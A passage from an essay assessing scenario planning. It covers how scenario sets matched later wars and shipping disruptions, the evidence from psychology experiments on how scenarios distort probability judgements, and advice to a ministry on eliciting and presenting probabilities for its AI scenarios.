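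The events leading to each outcome match reality less well than the outcomes do. In the scenario for the war in Ukraine, Russia masses its forces and attacks, as it did in reality, but first Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia. In the scenario with only a war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first. In reality, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites before Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. All three wars were under way at once for several days in June 2025, but no scenario contains more than two.

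The score also benefits from a looser definition of war in the results than in the starting data. In the starting data, a pair counts as at war only if each side used force at least 280 times in a week of news reports. For the results, Abdelwahed and colleagues accept any exchange in which both sides struck the other's forces or territory. The three days of fighting between Iran and the United States might not have passed the stricter test.

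Hindsight is a more serious worry. Abdelwahed and colleagues built the model after the wars, and five of its six countries fought in them. A team building it in January 2021 might have chosen India and Pakistan instead of Israel and Iran. Abdelwahed and colleagues took precautions, such as setting the thresholds for hostility using news from 2020, but they couldn't forget the wars of the past five years when they wrote rules for how wars begin. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

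The same problem is clearer in the second model, which covers shipping routes. The Suez scenarios include one in which the canal is blocked and ships sail around Africa, as happened in March 2021 when the *Ever Given* ran aground. Abdelwahed and colleagues had used that accident to decide how far traffic must drop before the program classifies a route as closed, so they rightly don't count this match as a success.

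The diversion of container ships from the Red Sea, which began in December 2023, counts as a match, although the program attributed it to a blockage that the authorities later cleared and the real cause was attacks on ships. The program did not predict that Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin would halt production at European plants in January 2024 because parts and materials were late. Manufacturers had most reason to fear such a halt, but the limit of five events had ruled it out.

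For the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz, the program returned the same three kinds of outcome: the route closed, ships diverted, or both. One of these outcomes occurred at Panama, one at Baltimore and none at Hormuz. The scenarios correctly included such disruptions as possibilities but did not indicate which route was in more danger.

How much a false alarm counts against a set of scenarios depends on whether the scenarios exclude one another. The ministry's four scenarios do, so at least three of them must fail to happen, and those three shouldn't count against the set. Wars between different pairs of countries can all happen, so each war in a set that doesn't happen is a separate error. The harm from such an error depends on how the user responds. A trading company that reads about a war between Russia and the United States may waste an afternoon, or it may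 sell a profitable business unnecessarily.

### How many sets it takes to score a ranking

Ordinal labels, such as "most likely", are the hardest part to score. In 1972 Wack's team called its family of disruption scenarios the most likely, and a disruption came, but one success is little evidence that such labels are reliable. The other scenario makers attached no ranks that anyone could check. None of these cases had pre-set triggers, so the cases can't show whether triggers give reliable warnings.

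A scorer could test labels by collecting many sets of four ranked scenarios and recording, for each set, the rank of the scenario closest to what happened. If the labels contain no information, each rank should come up equally often, and the average will be 2.5. If the analysts are fairly good, and the closest scenario was ranked first 40% of the time, second 30%, third 20% and fourth 10%, the average will be 2.0.

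The difference is small enough that luck can hide it. A scorer who uses the average place needs about 30 sets to have an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% risk of a false positive. One who counts only how often first place comes up needs nearly 60, because that method ignores the order of the other three. Both numbers are much larger if the analysts are less skilled than this.

It is unclear whether anyone has scored ordinal labels over that many scenario sets. A ministry that publishes one set every four years would need more than a century to produce enough on its own. Thirty ministries could pool their results, but only if they ranked scenarios on unrelated subjects. If they all ranked futures for AI in 2030, the same events would decide every set. They would also have to write down in advance how they will choose the scenario closest to what happened, and include the sets that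 failed when they pool the results.

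## What scenarios do to judgement and decisions

A set of scenarios may help or mislead the people who use it, however well it matches later events. Supporters claim that scenarios improve forecasts, reduce overconfidence, and lead to better decisions or results. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a scenario workshop can do one of these things without the others. For example, a manager might become less sure about next year's sales without predicting them any better.

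There is little evidence on how scenario planning affects judgement, although the method is popular. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Phadnis and colleagues searched for experiments on whether it influenced managers' judgement and found three, all with students.

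### Why a good story seems likely

Morgan and Keith objected to detailed climate storylines because added detail makes a story seem more probable even though it makes the story less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error, the conjunction fallacy, in a 1983 paper. They ran one of their tests at a 1982 forecasting conference, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any future with both events includes a suspension.

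Mentioning the invasion raised the estimates because it gave a reason for the suspension. People who read only about a suspension had to think of a cause themselves, and many probably couldn't think of a convincing one. Scenario writers work hard to supply convincing causes, so a well-written scenario may mislead its readers more than a clumsy one.

People also give an outcome a higher total probability when someone splits it into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this in 1994 by asking Stanford students about causes of death. The students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%. Naming a part reminds people of cases they had overlooked, and they judge each part by itself without lowering their estimates for the others enough.

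Splitting a category raised the students' total estimate whether their first estimate was too low or too high. Natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths, so the higher total was closer to the truth. The true share of unnatural causes was below 10%, but the students estimated 32% for them as a single category and 53% when they were split into three parts.

A scenario set combines these two effects. Details make each story seem more likely, and the set splits the future into several such stories.

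### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts' accuracy over about twenty years. One chapter tests scenario consultants' claim that their exercises cure overconfidence. According to a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2006), Tetlock had experts imagine many ways Canada might break up and many possible futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities summed to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada summed to 158%.

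The experts had begun with the general idea of a break-up of Canada and then worked through increasingly specific versions. In one, Quebec leaves, the eastern Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers its prospects with the United States. Each version was vivid enough to seem possible, and the experts found it hard to keep all the other outcomes in mind.

Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big theory, and foxes, who combine many ideas and criticise their own. Steve LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the scenario exercises inflated the foxes' probabilities more than the hedgehogs', and affected specialists more than professionals from other fields. The inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. According to Caplan,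 foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. They knew enough to think of a believable path to almost any outcome, and were open-minded enough to take it seriously.

This is a problem for scenario planners because the exercise did most damage to the judgement of foxes, who were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's study. When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities did not add up to 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise. Foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during it, so the scenarios still influenced their forecasts after they had corrected the total.

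Whether the exercises made forecasts less accurate is less certain. Caplan says they did, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened. LeCompte calls the evidence limited, which seems the better reading, because Canada stayed together and any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely would look harmful in hindsight. But LeCompte also reports that experts already overestimated the probability of change before any exercise, so scenarios probably push them further in the wrong direction. Assigning a total of 158% to mutually exclusive outcomes is also a mistake, whatever happens to Canada.

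The exercises did reduce hindsight bias, people's tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. When experts worked through scenarios based on what they had faced, they remembered their forecasts more accurately, though some of the bias remained. A team reviewing an old scenario set could use the same kind of exercise, but a written record of the forecasts is more reliable than memory.

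### Sales forecasts and forecasting tournaments

Business experiments give little support to the claim that scenarios improve forecasts. In 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol found that giving people several scenarios did not make their sales forecasts more accurate. In 2019, Paul Goodwin and two colleagues reported that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can harm demand forecasts and the production decisions based on them. But Goodwin also co-wrote the review by Wright and colleagues, which concludes that scenario planning can be a useful tool for complex problems on which people's values conflict.

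Both experiments concern quantities that companies can usually forecast from past sales. They are therefore good evidence against adding scenarios to routine forecasts, but weaker evidence about a ten-year decision with no comparable record.

A more favourable case comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock helped lead in the American forecasting tournament of 2011–2015. The project trained forecasters in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development for less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, considers this a rare example of teaching people about their biases and improving their judgement.

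The scenario course taught people to question assumptions, identify drivers and consider the best and worst cases. It also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must sum to 100%, a rule Tetlock's earlier experts had broken after imagining their scenarios. The course may have helped because it included this rule, so its results don't show that stories improve forecasts. A ministry that copies only the storytelling shouldn't expect the same benefit.

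### Students' confidence

Someone is overconfident if they are right less often than they expect to be. If a manager's 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time, the ranges are too narrow.

Phadnis and colleagues describe two early experiments that reached opposite conclusions about whether scenarios make forecasters less confident. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast figures for strategic issues they had chosen, such as profit margins and market shares. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges around their forecasts, which suggests they had become less confident. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that read none.

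Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges simply because they thought about the question again. Schoemaker's students also knew more about their topics than the psychology students did about theirs. The two experiments recorded different things, and a person can give a wider range while feeling surer of the forecast in the middle of it. Neither result shows whether the students' confidence became more accurate. Nobody can fully check this for Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts until the 2040s.

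Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that students showed less framing bias after using scenarios, meaning that the wording of a problem had less influence on their choices. Someone with framing bias might prefer an operation with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. The students also rated their own decisions as better, but this result is less useful because people who have just spent hours on an exercise have a reason to believe that it helped.

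### Transport experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested professional decision-makers in three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. The agencies invited company heads, transport executives, government planners and others who knew the region, and told them their evaluations would inform the agencies' real plans.

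The researchers had four scenarios, built on a two-by-two grid, and used three or four of them in each workshop. They assigned each expert to one scenario at random, while making sure that every group had a similar mix of professions. The procedure had five steps:

1. Before seeing any scenario, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were.
2. The experts read a brochure about their own scenario. At the workshop, they watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need.
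3. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. They voted with poker chips and could change their votes after a discussion.
4. They answered the original questions again.
5. After lunch, everyone watched the videos for all the scenarios and compared the groups' votes. Then they answered the questions a third time.

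Participants in the first workshop, at a state transport department, considered 16 investments. The table compares the 343 judgements for which an expert answered yes or no at both the start and the end.

| Judgement | Before any scenario | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Make the investment | 274 | 249 |
| Don't make it | 69 | 94 |
| Highly certain | 158 | 157 |
| Somewhat certain | 133 | 120 |
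| Somewhat uncertain | 47 | 58 |
| Highly uncertain | 5 | 8 |

In 189 cases (55%), the expert changed the recommendation, the level of confidence or both, but the overall distribution of confidence didn't change significantly (p = 0.13). In the second workshop, at a port, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements (69%), while average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814. Scenarios therefore didn't make these experts more or less confident overall, but they may have corrected some experts' overconfidence while making others too sure, since those changes could cancel out in an average.

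After working with one scenario, the experts had a higher opinion of investments that were useful in it and a lower opinion of those that weren't. How confident they had been beforehand affected how much their opinions changed.

The studies had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some experts would have changed their answers when asked a second time, even without a workshop. The port measured confidence on a seven-point scale and the state department on a four-point scale, so small, meaningless changes were more likely to show up at the port. This may explain part of the difference between 69% and 55%. Researchers could measure this noise by asking experts the same questions twice before showing them any scenarios.

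Noise does not explain the direction of the changes well, though, because the experts' opinions followed the scenario they happened to get. The group discussion may have contributed, and so may a wish to stay consistent with the vote they had just cast in front of colleagues, although the questionnaires were anonymous.

Each expert read a randomly assigned scenario, so being given a future with busy ports was no evidence that ports would be busy. Experts could reasonably learn from the scenario what a port would need in that future, but not that the future was more likely. Their advice for the next 30 years still moved towards the future they had read about. An agency that shows its advisers only one scenario may therefore be steering their advice towards it.

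After using several scenarios, the experts preferred more flexible ways to make some of the investments. This is the best evidence that scenarios affect decisions as their supporters intend. But flexibility costs money, and whether it's worth buying depends on how likely each future is, so a person who overestimates the chance of every unusual future will pay for too many precautions.

### Company results

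The claim that scenario planning improves company results has the weakest support. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, which found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits and returns on capital. But strong companies may have more time and money for scenario workshops. Companies that use scenarios may also be better at budgeting, hiring and research, any of which could explain the profits. A better study would record companies' results for several years before and after they adopted the method, and compare them with the results of similar companies that didn't.

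Success stories are even less reliable. Wright and colleagues point out that anecdotes of a method working in one case are weak evidence that it works in general. Companies have little reason to publicise a workshop that changed nothing, and scenarios can also contribute to bad decisions, as with Shell's investment in nuclear reactors.

Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, cite a review of 23 public projects from 2003 to 2014 in which local people helped to build the scenarios. The reviewers found evidence in only two projects of effects lasting more than a year after the project ended. Some of the other 21 may also have had lasting effects, which are easy to miss if nobody returns to look for them. In a separate set of projects with farming communities in India, Indonesia and the Philippines, people took local action after the exercises, but it was too early to say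 what the action had achieved.

Cairns and Wright also question the long-term benefits of the Mont Fleur scenarios, a famous set about South Africa after apartheid. They cite the country's worsening position in an index of perceived corruption and its rank of 105th out of 156 in the World Happiness Report. These figures are a poor test of the scenarios because so much else affects a country's corruption and happiness. For the same reason, good results wouldn't have shown that the scenarios worked.

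### Better conversations and readiness

Many defenders would judge a scenario exercise by whether it brings people with different interests into the same discussion, challenges assumptions they no longer notice, and prepares them to act when conditions change, rather than by forecasts or profits. Wright and colleagues include these aims among the qualities of a good method for complex problems, along with producing robust plans and ending with named people responsible for agreed actions.

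That reply is reasonable, because a fire drill can be useful even in a year without a fire. But people can test a fire drill by timing how quickly everyone leaves the building. If no result could count against the claim that scenarios make people readier, a ministry has no reason to pay for them.

Improving conversation is the easier aim to check. Before and after a workshop, each participant could privately list what could go wrong with the plan. Observers who don't know which lists came first could then count the serious risks and see whether junior staff's concerns had reached the senior managers. A control group should spend the same number of days discussing the plan without scenarios, since time away from the office might help by itself.

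To test readiness, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of similar organisations to hold the workshop this year and the rest to hold it next year. Every organisation would get the workshop, which should make it easier to recruit those that need the advice. Before the second group holds its workshops, all the organisations would go through the same simulated crisis, which should not closely resemble any of the scenarios. Judges would record how soon each organisation noticed the change, whether it had a usable alternative, and how much its response cost.

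The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of organisations would respond in time without scenarios and 60% with them (both figures are illustrative). The researchers would need about 42 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false positive. Detecting a smaller benefit would require many more organisations.

Even organisations that pass such a test may fail to act in a real crisis. Cairns and Wright warn that powerful groups can block plans that threaten their interests, sometimes while supporting those plans in public. A community may understand its future well but be unable to act because the government refuses it a permit. A long-term evaluation should therefore record which actions people proposed, which they carried out and who stopped the rest. Cairns and Wright think the evaluation should cover many projects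 and take place a decade or more after they end.

### When to ask for probabilities

The experiments give the ministry good reason to collect probabilities before anyone reads the stories. In *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) collected the experts' first judgements two to six days before the workshop. The ministry can do the same with its regional managers by sending them only the definitions of the four combinations and of "none of these", without titles, names or plots, and asking for five probabilities. It can then ask the same question after they have read the stories.

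One manager's illustrative answers show why adding up the numbers is only part of the check:

| Outcome | Before reading | After reading | After reading, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Unregulated acceleration | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Regulated growth | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| Stall | 5% | 24% | 15% |
| None of these | 35% | 24% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 160% | 100% |

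Dividing every answer by 1.6 corrects the total, but Stall still has three times its original probability and "none of these" has less than half. The manager has moved probability from the futures without a story to those with one. This could cost the ministry money. A precaution that costs €2 million and saves €10 million in Stall is worth buying only if Stall's probability is above 20%. The manager would have rejected it before reading the stories but would buy it afterwards if they used the unscaled 24%.

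The ministry should therefore return to the first answers and ask for a reason for each change. Learning that data centres take two to four years to build is a good reason to revise a probability, but being able to picture the event is not.

If the total is still wrong, the ministry can ask a series of questions with two possible answers, because Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities for two alternatives usually sum to about 100%. The first question is whether 2030 will match any of the four scenarios. If the manager says 65%, the probabilities of the four scenarios must sum to 65%, so raising one means lowering another. The ministry can also ask half of its managers this first question and ask the other half about each scenario separately. If the first half say 65% on average and the second half's average answers for the four scenarios sum to 90%, asking about the scenarios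 separately has probably added about 25 points.

### How to present the set

Readers should see all the scenarios before they recommend anything, because the transport experts' advice moved towards whichever scenario they had studied. The first page of the ministry's document defines the four combinations and lists their labels and ranges. It also gives examples of "none of these" from the dropped combinations, so that readers are less likely to forget the futures that have no story.

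The stories that follow should be about equally long and detailed, since Tetlock's experts inflated the probabilities of detailed scenarios the most. If one path needs more explanation, the extra material can go in an appendix. The ministry also prints the stories in a different order for different offices. This is a precaution, since none of the experiments described here tested order. It costs almost nothing and lets the ministry check whether offices that read about Stall first worry about it most.

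Like the officials who rated the scenarios, workshop participants should write down their recommendations privately before the discussion. They should do so again afterwards, and the ministry should keep both versions.

The ministry can still write detailed stories, because managers need the detail to work out what clerks would have to learn if AI beat top experts, or what to do with a half-empty training centre. It can use the stories for this planning and base its probabilities on the definitions.
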